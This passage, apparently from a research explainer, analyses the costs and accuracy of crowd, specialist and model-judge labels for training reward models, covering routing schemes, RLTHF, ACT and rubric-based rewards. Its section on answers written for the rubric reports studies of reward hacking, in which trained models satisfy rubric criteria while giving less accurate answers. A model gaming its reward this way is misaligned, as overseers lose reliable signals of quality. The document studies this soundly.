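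The researchers used 12 simulated tasks, such as making a robot run or twirl a pen. Each reward model started with eight labels and could receive 60 more, for comparisons chosen from a pool of 150,000. With simulated labels, choosing comparisons by information gain clearly beat choosing them at random for three of the five methods. For the researchers' own method, the advantage was small enough to be chance, and for the fifth, choosing by information gain did slightly worse.

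They then replaced the simulated labels with real crowd labels. None of the five methods learned the preferences well, and none did better by choosing comparisons than by taking them at random.

Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowdworkers had conflicting preferences, which the reward models couldn't represent because the models assume a single annotator. They didn't test this explanation. Real crowdworkers may also make mistakes that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe, in which case the algorithm's estimates of information gain would be wrong from the start. The reward models were also much smaller than language models, and a difference is hard to detect with only 60 labels.

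The result is a reason for caution about algorithms that choose the comparison and the annotator together, because half of their advantage is supposed to come from choosing the comparison. It is weaker evidence against choosing the annotator, since avoiding annotators who guess could still save money even if choosing the comparisons doesn't.

Before relying on such an algorithm, a developer can test this by training one reward model on comparisons the algorithm chose and another on the same number chosen at random, then scoring both on a separate random test set. With 5,000 crowd labels for each model, the training labels would cost $6,000 in wages, and the developer could keep them all for the final dataset.

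## Sending only the hard comparisons to specialists

The algorithms above choose an annotator separately for each label. A simpler design has two tiers. Crowdworkers or a language model label everything, a signal of difficulty picks out the comparisons they probably got wrong, and specialists label only those. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a study of labelling historical documents, describes the version where a model labels first as the dominant way to combine models with people, and cites reported savings of 50% to 96%. The savings depend on how well the signal identifies wrong labels, and on whether specialists do better on the comparisons it selects.

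### 10,000 comparisons, a fifth of them hard

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and 20% of them are hard. Crowdworkers are right 85% of the time on the easy ones and 55% on the hard ones, while specialists are right 90% of the time on both. A crowd label costs $0.60 and a specialist label $15. The developer buys one crowd label for each comparison, then uses a router, a rule that decides which comparisons to send to specialists. The router flags 80% of the hard comparisons and an equal number of easy ones, so its precision is 50%. Specialist labels then replace the crowd labels on those 3,200 comparisons.

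| Plan | Specialist labels | Cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd label each | 0 | $6,000 | 79.0% |
| Same, plus specialists for 3,200 random comparisons | 3,200 | $54,000 | 82.5% |
| Same, plus specialists for the 3,200 flagged ones | 3,200 | $54,000 | 85.4% |
| Same, plus specialists for exactly the hard ones | 2,000 | $36,000 | 86.0% |
| Specialists for everything | 10,000 | $150,000 | 90.0% |
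| Majority of five crowd labels each | 0 | $30,000 | 89.7% |

The improvement from the second tier follows a simple formula:

Gain in accuracy = share flagged × (specialists' accuracy − crowd's accuracy, both on the flagged comparisons)

Here that is 0.32 × (0.90 − 0.70), or 6.4 percentage points. Routing achieves 58% of the improvement specialists could make, for a third of the extra money. Half of the $48,000 for specialists still goes to easy comparisons, where they fix a net 80 labels at $300 each. The other half goes to hard comparisons, where they fix 560 labels at $43 each.

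The result also depends on specialists staying 90% accurate on the hard comparisons. If their accuracy fell to 72%, the earlier estimate for experts on difficult political texts, the same $54,000 would buy labels that are 82.5% accurate overall.

The last row of the table weakens the case for routing, because five crowdworkers cost less and, if their mistakes are independent, are right more often. Even with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the approximation used earlier puts the majority's accuracy at about 87%. But most of that improvement is on easy comparisons. On hard ones, the majority of five independent workers is right 59% of the time, against 83% for the routed plan. By the (2p − 1)² rule, a specialist's label is worth 64 crowd labels on a hard comparison but only 1.3 on an easy one. Routing therefore makes sense for a developer who needs accurate labels on the hard comparisons.

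### Signals of difficulty

Disagreement among crowdworkers is the obvious sign that a comparison is hard, but two labels per comparison aren't enough for it to work well. With the accuracies above and independent errors, two crowdworkers disagree on 50% of the hard comparisons and 26% of the easy ones, so only 33% of disagreements are on hard comparisons. Five crowdworkers give a better signal. They split 3–2 on 61% of the hard comparisons, and 49% of all 3–2 splits are on hard comparisons. Sending those splits to specialists would bring the total cost to about $68,000 and the accuracy to 94.7%. That beats buying a specialist label for every comparison, because five crowdworkers outperform one specialist on the easy ones.

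Language models can supply a similar signal for less. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions and measured their disagreement by vote entropy:

Disagreement = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the share of models that chose label i, and n is the number of models. The score is 0 when all six models agree, 0.39 when they split 3–3 between two labels, and 1 when each picks a different label. Experts then labelled disputed remarks and explained their reasoning, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. With the new instructions, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with instructions the experts had revised by hand over six months. The rewrite took only a few extra hours of expert time. An expert's explanation of a hard verdict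 can improve the labels on comparisons the expert never sees, a benefit that the cost per label doesn't include.

Using a single model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own verdict, costs even less. Sorting by topic needs no labels at all, since a developer can send every question about drug doses to a physician. *Whose Gold?* reports that on MultiPref, the expert and crowd pools disagreed no more often when the two models that wrote the answers were equally good than when one was much better, so evenly matched models did not signal a hard comparison there.

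### RLTHF: people correct a model's labels

The best-known test of routing on preference data uses the reward margin, which is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, worked with HH-RLHF and with TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback. The method has five steps:

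1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, following a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and sorts the comparisons by reward margin. A large positive margin means that the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A margin near or below zero suggests a mistake or a close call.
3. The sorted margins form a curve with two sharp bends. Labels above the upper bend are probably right. If that bend is at +3, say, the developer automatically reverses any label with a margin below −3, because the reward model rejects it so strongly.
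4. People label the next most suspect comparisons, starting just above that cutoff.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the model labels with the safest margins. Then the cycle starts again from the sorting.

To reduce human labelling further, the team ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset. People labelled 4% of that quarter in each round, or 1% of the full dataset. The final reward model then labelled the full dataset.

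| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Human labels, as a share of the dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy after retraining on the fully relabelled dataset | 91.8% | 89.6% |

Language models trained on the resulting labels also had higher win rates against the starting model, as scored by a model judge, than those trained on GPT-4o's labels or on the full set of human labels. The rates were 58.1%, 49.2% and 55.7%, respectively, on HH-RLHF, and 62.3%, 59.2% and 60.2% on TL;DR.

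The same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons raised accuracy by only about one point on HH-RLHF and less than two on TL;DR. But targeting the hard comparisons does not seem to be enough by itself. When Xu and colleagues kept the targeting but neither repeated the human labels nor filtered GPT-4o's, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% in five rounds. With both steps it reached 87.7%. The random baseline, as they describe it, mixed human labels with GPT-4o's, so it may have done badly because one in four of the remaining labels was wrong, and these errors outnumbered the corrections. The comparison also did not include a reward model trained only on the 6% of labels that came from humans. Since accuracy rises slowly with more data, several thousand clean labels might have done quite well without GPT-4o.

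The study had no expert condition and took its "human" labels from existing public datasets, so it did not measure what a specialist would add.

The researchers had also altered those labels by training a reward model on the original human choices and reversing the labels where it scored the rejected answer higher. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and they used the resulting labels as the ground truth in every experiment. These labels therefore agree with a reward model by construction, which favors a method that uses reward models to find errors. The changes also explain how accuracy on HH-RLHF could reach 90%, well above the estimated limit of 75% for the original labels.

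Xu and colleagues had reasons for altering the labels. Language models trained on the altered labels did better than those trained on the originals, and on HH-RLHF they won 55.7% of comparisons with the starting model, up from 51.0%. Xu and colleagues also explain that human mistakes cluster among the hard comparisons RLTHF selects, so wrong labels would spread through later rounds. These are fair reasons to clean the reference, but doing so weakens the headline result, because a developer who hires ordinary crowdworkers for the flagged 6% would get labels with those mistakes and then repeat each label four times. Specialists might avoid the mistakes, which is the strongest reason to use specialists in such a system, but the study did not test this.

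### How 6% became an expert discount

At the prices used above, crowdworkers would label all of HH-RLHF for about $97,000. Labeling only the 6% that RLTHF needs would cost $5,800 with crowdworkers and $145,000 with specialists. The saving comes from having a model label the other 94%, and it disappears if specialists label the rest at 25 times the crowdworker price.

RLTHF compared having people label part of the data with having the same annotators label all of it, so it doesn't show how experts compare with crowdworkers. Yet *Why Crowdsourced RLHF Fails for Code and Math Models*, a page by the vendor Claru, cites it as evidence that experts need only 6% to 7% as many labels as crowdworkers to train an equally good reward model. The page also wrongly expands the T in RLTHF as "Transformative" and credits the paper to the wrong authors.

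Even at the prices Claru gives, the smaller number of expert labels would not save money. Claru puts the price of an expert label at 50 to 100 times that of a crowd label. An expert dataset with 6% as many labels at 50 times the price would cost 3 times as much as the crowd's, and one with 7% as many at 100 times the price would cost 7 times as much. The expert dataset would save money only if the price ratio were below about 17 with 6% as many labels, or about 14 with 7%. The same page lists prices of $50 to $120 for experts and $0.02 to $0.09 for the crowd, which imply a ratio of at least 550. At that ratio, the expert dataset would cost more than 30 times as much.

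According to the page, experts also prevent failed training runs, which cost $50,000 to $200,000 each in computing. At its most favorable prices, 100,000 crowd labels cost $9,000 and 6,000 expert labels cost $300,000, so avoiding one such failure wouldn't cover the difference. Its more sensible practical advice is to use crowdworkers for tone and formatting, and experts for code, mathematics and science. This divides the work by topic and doesn't depend on the 6% figure.

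### Review budgets and a third route

RLTHF trains a reward model to find likely errors, but a developer can also ask a language model to look for them. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label six datasets, including everyday photographs, car models, tweets and yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A critic, either GPT-4o again or another model, estimated the probability that each label was wrong. People then reviewed the labels with the highest estimates until the budget ran out. The method is called Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT).

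The natural budget for human review is the model's error rate, because a perfect critic would flag only the wrong labels. GPT-4o was wrong on 11.5% of the photographs, so people reviewed 11.5% of them. Lin and colleagues found that models trained on the corrected labels came within two percentage points of models trained on human labels for most datasets, with 70% to 90% less human work. Because real critics make mistakes, Lin and colleagues recommend adding a buffer to the budget. A buffer of 10% nearly closed the remaining gap on four datasets and narrowed it on the other two. To choose the models, they suggest testing several on a small set of human labels, then using the most accurate one to label and the second most accurate as the critic.

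A developer may also want to try a more expensive model before paying a person. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, built a system for the online retailer Wayfair that chooses among a cheap model, the same model with extended reasoning, and human review. The task was to decide whether a photograph could serve as a product's main image under 11 rules. A small neural network predicts the chance that each model is right and the chance that both are wrong. An item goes to a person if both models are likely to fail, or if neither has a good enough chance of being right. Otherwise the router picks the reasoning model only if

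chance that reasoning is right − chance that the cheap model is right > λ × extra cost

where λ is a price on computing that training adjusts to fit the budget. The system was right on 82.8% of 1,405 test items and sent 21.7% of them to people. The cheap model alone scored 68.0% and the reasoning model 69.3%. Even a router that always knew which model was right would have reached only 79.1% without people, because both models failed on a fifth of the items.

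The 82.8% counts every human answer as correct. If people were right 90% of the time, it would fall to 80.6%. A simpler rule, which sent an item to a person whenever both models reported low confidence, scored 82.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The elaborate router had a clearer advantage in computing, saving 66% of the reasoning cost compared with the simpler rule's 55%. But it needed 6,550 labelled items for training and 1,403 for setting its thresholds, while the simpler rule needed only the 1,403. Wayfair already had these labels from its checks before launch, but buying all 7,953 at $15 each would cost about $119,000, far more than routing saves on a dataset of 10,000 comparisons.

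A third study measured how well low confidence finds errors. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, trained classifiers to judge whether news articles were positive or negative about a person or organization, and examined the 10% of verdicts with the lowest confidence. These routers can be compared with the one in the worked example by asking what share of the wrong labels they flagged:

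| Router | Sent for review | Share of all errors flagged | Share of flagged labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, everyday photographs | 12% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Lin and colleagues, medical scans | 30% | 57% | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues, car models | 10% | 24% | 24% |
| Lyu and colleagues (errors by both models) | 22% | 53% | 51% |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, four datasets | 10% | 21–44% | 34–45% |
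| Worked example | 32% | 46% | 30% |

The worked example is therefore fairly realistic, although its router catches 80% of the hard comparisons. Many of the crowd's errors are on easy comparisons, and the router correctly leaves most of those with the crowd. The weakest critic in the table is GPT-4o checking its own labels for 196 car models, the task closest to specialist knowledge. A model that can't distinguish two cars also can't reliably detect when it has confused them. None of these tasks involved preferences, where errors are harder to define, so a router for comparisons may do worse.

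### Splitting the comparison instead of the dataset

With routing, one person does the whole job on each comparison. Gandhi and Strubell (2026), in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, propose dividing the job into steps that can go to different annotators. Experts first complete a small sample. The developer tests every annotator, human or model, on each step of the sample and assigns the step to the cheapest one that meets a quality threshold. If the total exceeds the budget, the developer has a strong annotator train a cheaper one for some of the steps, then uses an optimization to find the combination with the highest expected quality within the budget.

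In one project on marking names in text, people pointed out where each name was, and a model trained on 100 to 200 sentences found its exact boundaries. For preference labels, a crowdworker could identify the claim on which two answers differ, and a specialist could judge only that claim. On the question about Schrödinger's cat, a physicist asked to choose between "superposition" and "entanglement" needs seconds instead of ten minutes. If the specialist took two minutes per comparison at $90 an hour, the two steps together would cost $3.60 instead of $15.

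If a crowdworker overlooks the changed word, the comparison never reaches the physicist, who then can't correct the mistake. Gandhi and Strubell recommend giving the strongest annotator the step that the other steps depend on, but here the crowd goes first. They also warn that splitting a task makes people read the same material again, and a specialist who has to read both answers anyway saves very little time. Someone must also decide which answer wins when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Their proposal is mostly theoretical, and its optimization assumes that a cheap annotator becomes as good as its teacher, so a developer should measure the trained annotator's quality before relying on the plan.

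### When the second opinion doesn't help

Flagging an error is useful only if the next annotator corrects it. Chatterjee and colleagues found 90 wrong verdicts among 216 flagged ones in a set of Slovenian news articles. When a second classifier replaced the flagged verdicts, it corrected 24 but got 59 wrong that had been right. A language model that reconsidered the same verdicts corrected 11 and got 9 wrong that had been right. Perfect correction would have raised the score by 9.14 points, and the best method they tried raised it by 0.90. A specialist is presumably a better second annotator than either of these, but must still outperform the crowd on the flagged comparisons, not merely on average. At Wayfair, both models failed most often on subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus of the picture, on which human reviewers sometimes disagree too.

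The label specialists are checking may also influence them. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites research in which people who saw a model's suggestion tended to defer to it, felt more confident and worked no faster. Hiding the crowd's label from the specialist avoids this at no cost.

Disagreements that are supposed to get another review sometimes don't. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examines a multilingual benchmark labeled by two annotators, with a third pass to settle disagreements. On 10.6% of prompts, the annotators disagreed but there was no third pass, and the final label was almost always the first annotator's. When disagreements did get a third pass, the result matched the second annotator's label slightly more often than the first's (42.3% against 38.5%). About 40% of the Hindi prompts on which the annotators had agreed also went through a third pass. The released labels show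 none of this, so a developer who pays for escalation should check the vendor's records to confirm that it happened.

### Confident errors

The main weakness of two-tier routing is that nobody reviews mistakes the crowd agrees on. If 20% of crowdworkers can answer a question correctly and the rest choose the same wrong answer, five of them will split 3–2 on only about a quarter of such comparisons. On nearly three quarters, at least four will vote for the wrong answer, and a router based on disagreement will treat the comparison as easy. The router therefore misses the most errors where the most crowdworkers are wrong. It would have flagged none of the MultiPref comparisons where both crowdworkers agreed on one winner and both experts on the other. Panels of models can also agree on a wrong answer, as Kohli's did.

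Relying on reward margins can reinforce GPT-4o's consistent errors. If its labels consistently favor longer answers, a reward model trained on them will learn to score longer answers higher and give the mistaken labels large positive margins. RLTHF would then treat those labels as safe and train on them again in every round. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the confident end, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 comparisons for HH-RLHF. A general misunderstanding of the task would show up in such a sample, but an error confined to one topic could be missed, since a topic that makes up 2% of the dataset would contribute only about three comparisons.

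Lin and colleagues found that on most of their datasets, the labels didn't become fully correct until people had reviewed everything. In theory, some random reviewing can compensate. ACT's training loss for each item is

Loss = loss on model's label + (loss on human label − loss on model's label) × reviewed / chance of review

where "reviewed" is 1 if a person checked the item and 0 otherwise. An item with a 2% chance of review counts 50 times if a person happens to check it, because it stands in for 49 similar items that nobody checked. On average this removes the effect of the missed errors, provided that every item has some chance of review. In practice a few items receive enormous weights. On the car models, training with this kind of sampling gave 11.5% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for human labels and 83.7% for GPT-4o's uncorrected labels. The versions that worked, at about 86%, reviewed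 almost nothing except the most suspicious items, which leaves the confident errors in place.

Random review of unflagged comparisons is more useful for measuring the crowd's errors than for correcting them in the training data. In the worked example, specialists could relabel 200 of the 6,800 unflagged comparisons for $3,000, which would show how often they overturn the crowd to within about six percentage points. Some disagreement is normal because specialists are also wrong 10% of the time. But if they overturn most of the crowd's verdicts on one topic, such as drug interactions, the developer can send every comparison on that topic to a specialist, however confident the crowd seems.

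## Model judges and expert-written rubrics as substitutes for expert comparisons

In 2023, AlpacaFarm used language models to imitate crowdworkers' preferences. By late 2026, a model judge can label a comparison for about a cent, so developers no longer need a crowd to get cheap labels, and specialists have to contribute something the judge lacks. Specialists can label the comparisons that the judge gets wrong, and they can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer that a model then applies to any number of answers.

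### A comparison for a cent

Developers pay for language models by the token, a word or part of one. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-5.2's batch price as $0.875 per million tokens read and $7 per million written. A short prompt, two 800-word answers and some instructions come to about 2,500 tokens. If the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning, a verdict costs $0.0043, and asking again with the answers in reverse order brings the total to $0.0086. Having a person read the same text once would cost $1.40 for a crowdworker at $12 an hour, about $10.50 for a specialist at $90, and $58 for an oncologist at $500, the top rate that *Metric Match* (2026) mentions. For the two 20,000-word agent records that cost $250 to read at $90 an hour, the judge costs about 10 cents.

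By the (2p − 1)² rule, a one-cent model judge that is right only 53% of the time gives as much information per dollar as a $0.60 crowdworker who is right 70% of the time. If each comparison also costs $5 to prepare, the judge has to be right 69% of the time to match that crowdworker, and 70% to match a $15 specialist who is right 90% of the time.

These figures hold only if the judge's mistakes are random, since more labels don't correct a consistent bias. It is therefore worth paying a specialist for comparisons where the judge is close to guessing or makes the same mistake every time.

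### How often judges agree with experts

Most recent studies measure agreement on single criteria, such as whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance, rather than agreement on which of two answers is better.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine judge configurations on 997 such verdicts about health advice in Japan. The commercial judges cost $0.0008 to $0.006 per verdict. All nine scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on balanced F1, which is close to plain accuracy here because answers met about half of the criteria. Two physicians scored only 0.76 against each other. The gap doesn't show that the judges were better than the physicians, because the researchers scored the judges against verdicts corrected in a further review, but scored the physicians against each other's uncorrected ones. If the physicians' mistakes were independent, their agreement implies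 that each was right roughly 86% of the time, about the same as the best judge.

*PRBench* (2025) reports a similar result for professional reasoning. The small model o4-mini agreed with experts with a kappa of 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.59.

On other tasks, experts clearly outperform model judges. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) hired people with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience to judge reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. These experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.91, while the best of more than 40 model judges reached a macro-F1 of 79% against the experts' verdicts. If that score is read as accuracy, an expert's verdict carries 2.7 times as much information as the judge's. Reviewers had marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement, and this review may explain why people could apply the final versions so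 consistently.

A judge's reliability also varies from task to task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with physicians on five clinical tasks, and no judge matched the physicians on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with each other, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed only about 30% of the time. On questions about managing a patient's care, the best judge reached 84%, compared with 95% for the physicians.

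A developer therefore needs some expert labels from its own task before trusting a judge, and the same labels can improve the judge. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open-weight model on 93 physician-scored answers to two of the diagnostic cases, which raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. At ten minutes each and $90 an hour, 93 scores would cost $1,395. Neither adding example answers to the prompt nor optimizing the prompt automatically improved the model consistently.

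Checking model judges against crowd labels is a poor substitute for checking them against expert labels, because on MultiPref the judges agreed slightly more with the crowd than with the experts. In the video study, replacing any member of a panel of two experts and two non-experts with a model significantly lowered agreement within the panel. However, the task was ambiguous, and the two experts agreed with each other less than one of them agreed with a non-expert.

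### A rubric for one question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a user's question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit for dissolved ions), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150.

| Criterion | Points |
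|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 |
| Explains what the patient's base deficit indicates | 2 |
| Recommends the full dose without mentioning its risks | −1 |

Suppose an answer correctly calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it. It earns 5 and 3 points and loses 1, which leaves 7 of the 22 available points, a score of 0.32. An answer that recommends 150 mEq and covers everything else scores 1. A physician comparing the two would presumably choose the second, but that label wouldn't help anyone score a third answer. With the rubric, a model can score the third answer and every later one. But the model will apply the criteria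 rigidly, so an answer that made a good case for 200 mEq might lose 5 points.

GPT-4o wrote this rubric from the reference answer. Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations. The project involved 262 physicians, and its rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that HealthBench's model grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians. Its agreement with physicians and their agreement with each other both ranged from 55% to 75%. Across the 60,896 physician verdicts in the analysis, physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of verdicts were "met", much of the agreement would have arisen by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is just under 0.4. The trained readers who compared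 literary passages agreed about equally well (0.41), so written criteria don't remove disagreement between experts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by choosing or writing more complete prompts.

### Cost per judged answer

The expert's time is a fixed cost for each prompt, and only the model's work grows with the number of answers:

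Cost per judged answer = W / N + c × j

Here W is the cost of writing the rubric, N is the number of answers judged with it, c is the number of criteria and j is the model's price per verdict.

For ProfBench, experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, or $900 to $1,800 at $90 an hour. The work included inventing a difficult prompt, writing 15 to 60 criteria and grading three answers. A shorter rubric for an existing prompt might take an hour, though none of these studies timed one. The table assumes 13 criteria, roughly the average in JHealthBench-L, at $0.002 per verdict.

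| Answers judged | One-hour rubric | Ten-hour rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $45.03 | $450.03 |
| 16 | $5.65 | $56.28 |
| 80 | $1.15 | $11.28 |
| 1,000 | $0.12 | $0.93 |

A $15 specialist comparison covers two answers, so it costs $7.50 per answer. The one-hour rubric becomes cheaper than specialist comparisons from the 13th answer, and the ten-hour rubric from the 121st. Reinforcement learning quickly produces this many answers. Gunjal and colleagues had the language model write 16 answers to each prompt, so five passes through the data would use each rubric 80 times.

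But this cost comparison favors rubrics, because a reward model trained on a sample of specialist comparisons can score all later answers for almost nothing, including answers to new prompts, while the bicarbonate rubric works for only one question. One-hour rubrics for 10,000 prompts would cost $900,000, plus about $21,000 for the model to judge 80 answers to each prompt. A developer could buy 60,000 specialist comparisons for the $900,000 alone. Which purchase is better depends on which trains the better language model, not on the cost per judged answer.

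Having a model draft the criteria reduces the cost of writing them. When Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, specialists accepted the model's proposal for 81% of criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. However, the model worked from criteria that physicians had already written, and it tended to add detail. Physicians had to remove redundant criteria and correct the weights.

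Reusing a rubric also repeats its mistakes. More than a third of the problems corrected in that project came from the original HealthBench rubrics, one of which awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medication. Other rubrics don't work outside the country they were written for. On a question about chest pain, the translated rubric accepted only Brazilian emergency numbers, so none of 54 answers earned the points for calling an ambulance. With the Japanese number in the rubric, 48 of them did.

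### Training with rubrics as the reward

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own model-written rubric. A GPT-4o-mini judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 against its rubric, and the score served as the reward. The trained model scored up to a relative 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on the same judge's scores without a rubric. With science prompts, the gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test.

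A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics. It used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

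Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer. If that holds elsewhere, a specialist could write one good answer and have a model write the rubric from it, which might take the specialist less time. The result may not hold where experts disagree about the right answer, as they often do in law.

The gains on HealthBench may come partly from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, because GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and graded the main results. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key. The study didn't include a reward model trained on experts' comparisons, which is the most important alternative here.

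### The same lawyers with rubrics and with comparisons

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubric scoring and pairwise comparison on the same 51 practicing lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared the same kind of answers in pairs.

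Comparisons picked the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring with a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes. By the (2p − 1)² rule, comparisons therefore gave about 40 times as much information per minute as rubric scores.

Much of that lead may come from length, because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers collected 300 more comparisons after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that portion, comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, barely more often than rubric scores, and the lead in information per minute would fall from 40 to about 5. This correction is uncertain because rubric scores may benefit from length too, and a longer legal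 analysis is sometimes better because it covers more exceptions.

The study measured only the time lawyers spent applying rubrics, leaving out the time spent writing them and the savings from having a model apply them. However, all eight model judges in the study also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model with either kind of feedback. No study seems to have trained models with both kinds using equal amounts of expert time, so we don't know which makes better use of a specialist's hour in training.

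About three quarters of the time, lawyers gave a better and a worse answer the same score on a given criterion. This supports a common objection to rubrics, that experts recognize qualities they can't list in advance, such as persuasive force or good strategy. But badly chosen criteria would produce the same pattern, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

One reply is to extract the criteria from experts' choices. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model lists the differences between the chosen and rejected answers and writes a rubric from them. The method keeps the rubric only if a model that follows it also picks the chosen answer. Experts still compare answers, but each comparison also yields criteria for later use.

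In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators write the rubric, a model uses it to score the answers, and people check the resulting pairs. The final dataset keeps only pairs where the person's judgment matches the automatic score, so it excludes cases where an expert notices something the rubric doesn't capture.

### Answers written for the rubric

A language model trained on rubric scores can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens.

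In the first, the judge misapplies the rubric. The researchers looked at medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to count as met. A panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these decisions early in training and 65% by the end. The most common mistake was accepting a two-part criterion when the answer met only half of it, such as giving 3 points for showing the bicarbonate calculation when the answer never mentions the lower dose. With a stronger judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% throughout training.

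A stronger judge doesn't help when the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or get right.

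*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medical consultations, where training raised coverage by 5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28.

These results come from model judges, and models also wrote the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training. Physicians' rubrics may be harder to exploit, since HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on what a response should avoid or get right, but most of its weight is on other criteria.

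Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the language model can't keep optimizing for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix a rubric's defects before training starts. Specialists could also write more criteria about likely errors. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the model-written versions of these criteria didn't change the score. They suggest that a model is bad at predicting which mistakes matter, a task that often takes human expertise. If so, specialists may add more by describing dangerous answers than by listing what a good answer contains.

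### Errors that judges share with the models they grade

A model judge may overlook a mistake because it would make the same one. It may also prefer answers from its own model family, although the evidence is mixed. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference among three leading judges on four clinical tasks. For ProfBench, Wang and colleagues found that some judges, particularly small ones, treated the three models they graded quite differently. GPT-4.1-nano's error varied by 13.8 percentage points from one model's answers to another's, compared with 0.9 for the full GPT-4.1.

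Using a judge from another model family is a cheap precaution. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge related to the one used in training also detected that answers had become worse, but underestimated the decline. Models from different families still make many of the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine did, and only labels from people can reveal an error that all the available judges share.

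### Where experts' hours go now

Some evidence suggests that expert work has moved from comparing answers to writing criteria, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The best account is *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese article by 科技迷M (2026) that draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data.

According to the article, chatbots trained on people's ratings sounded clever but remained unreliable. Models improved faster at programming, where a computer can test the result. AI companies then spent billions of dollars on professionals who could define good work in other fields. One copywriter joined several hundred people on a project for the data vendor Mercor. They wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took several hours.

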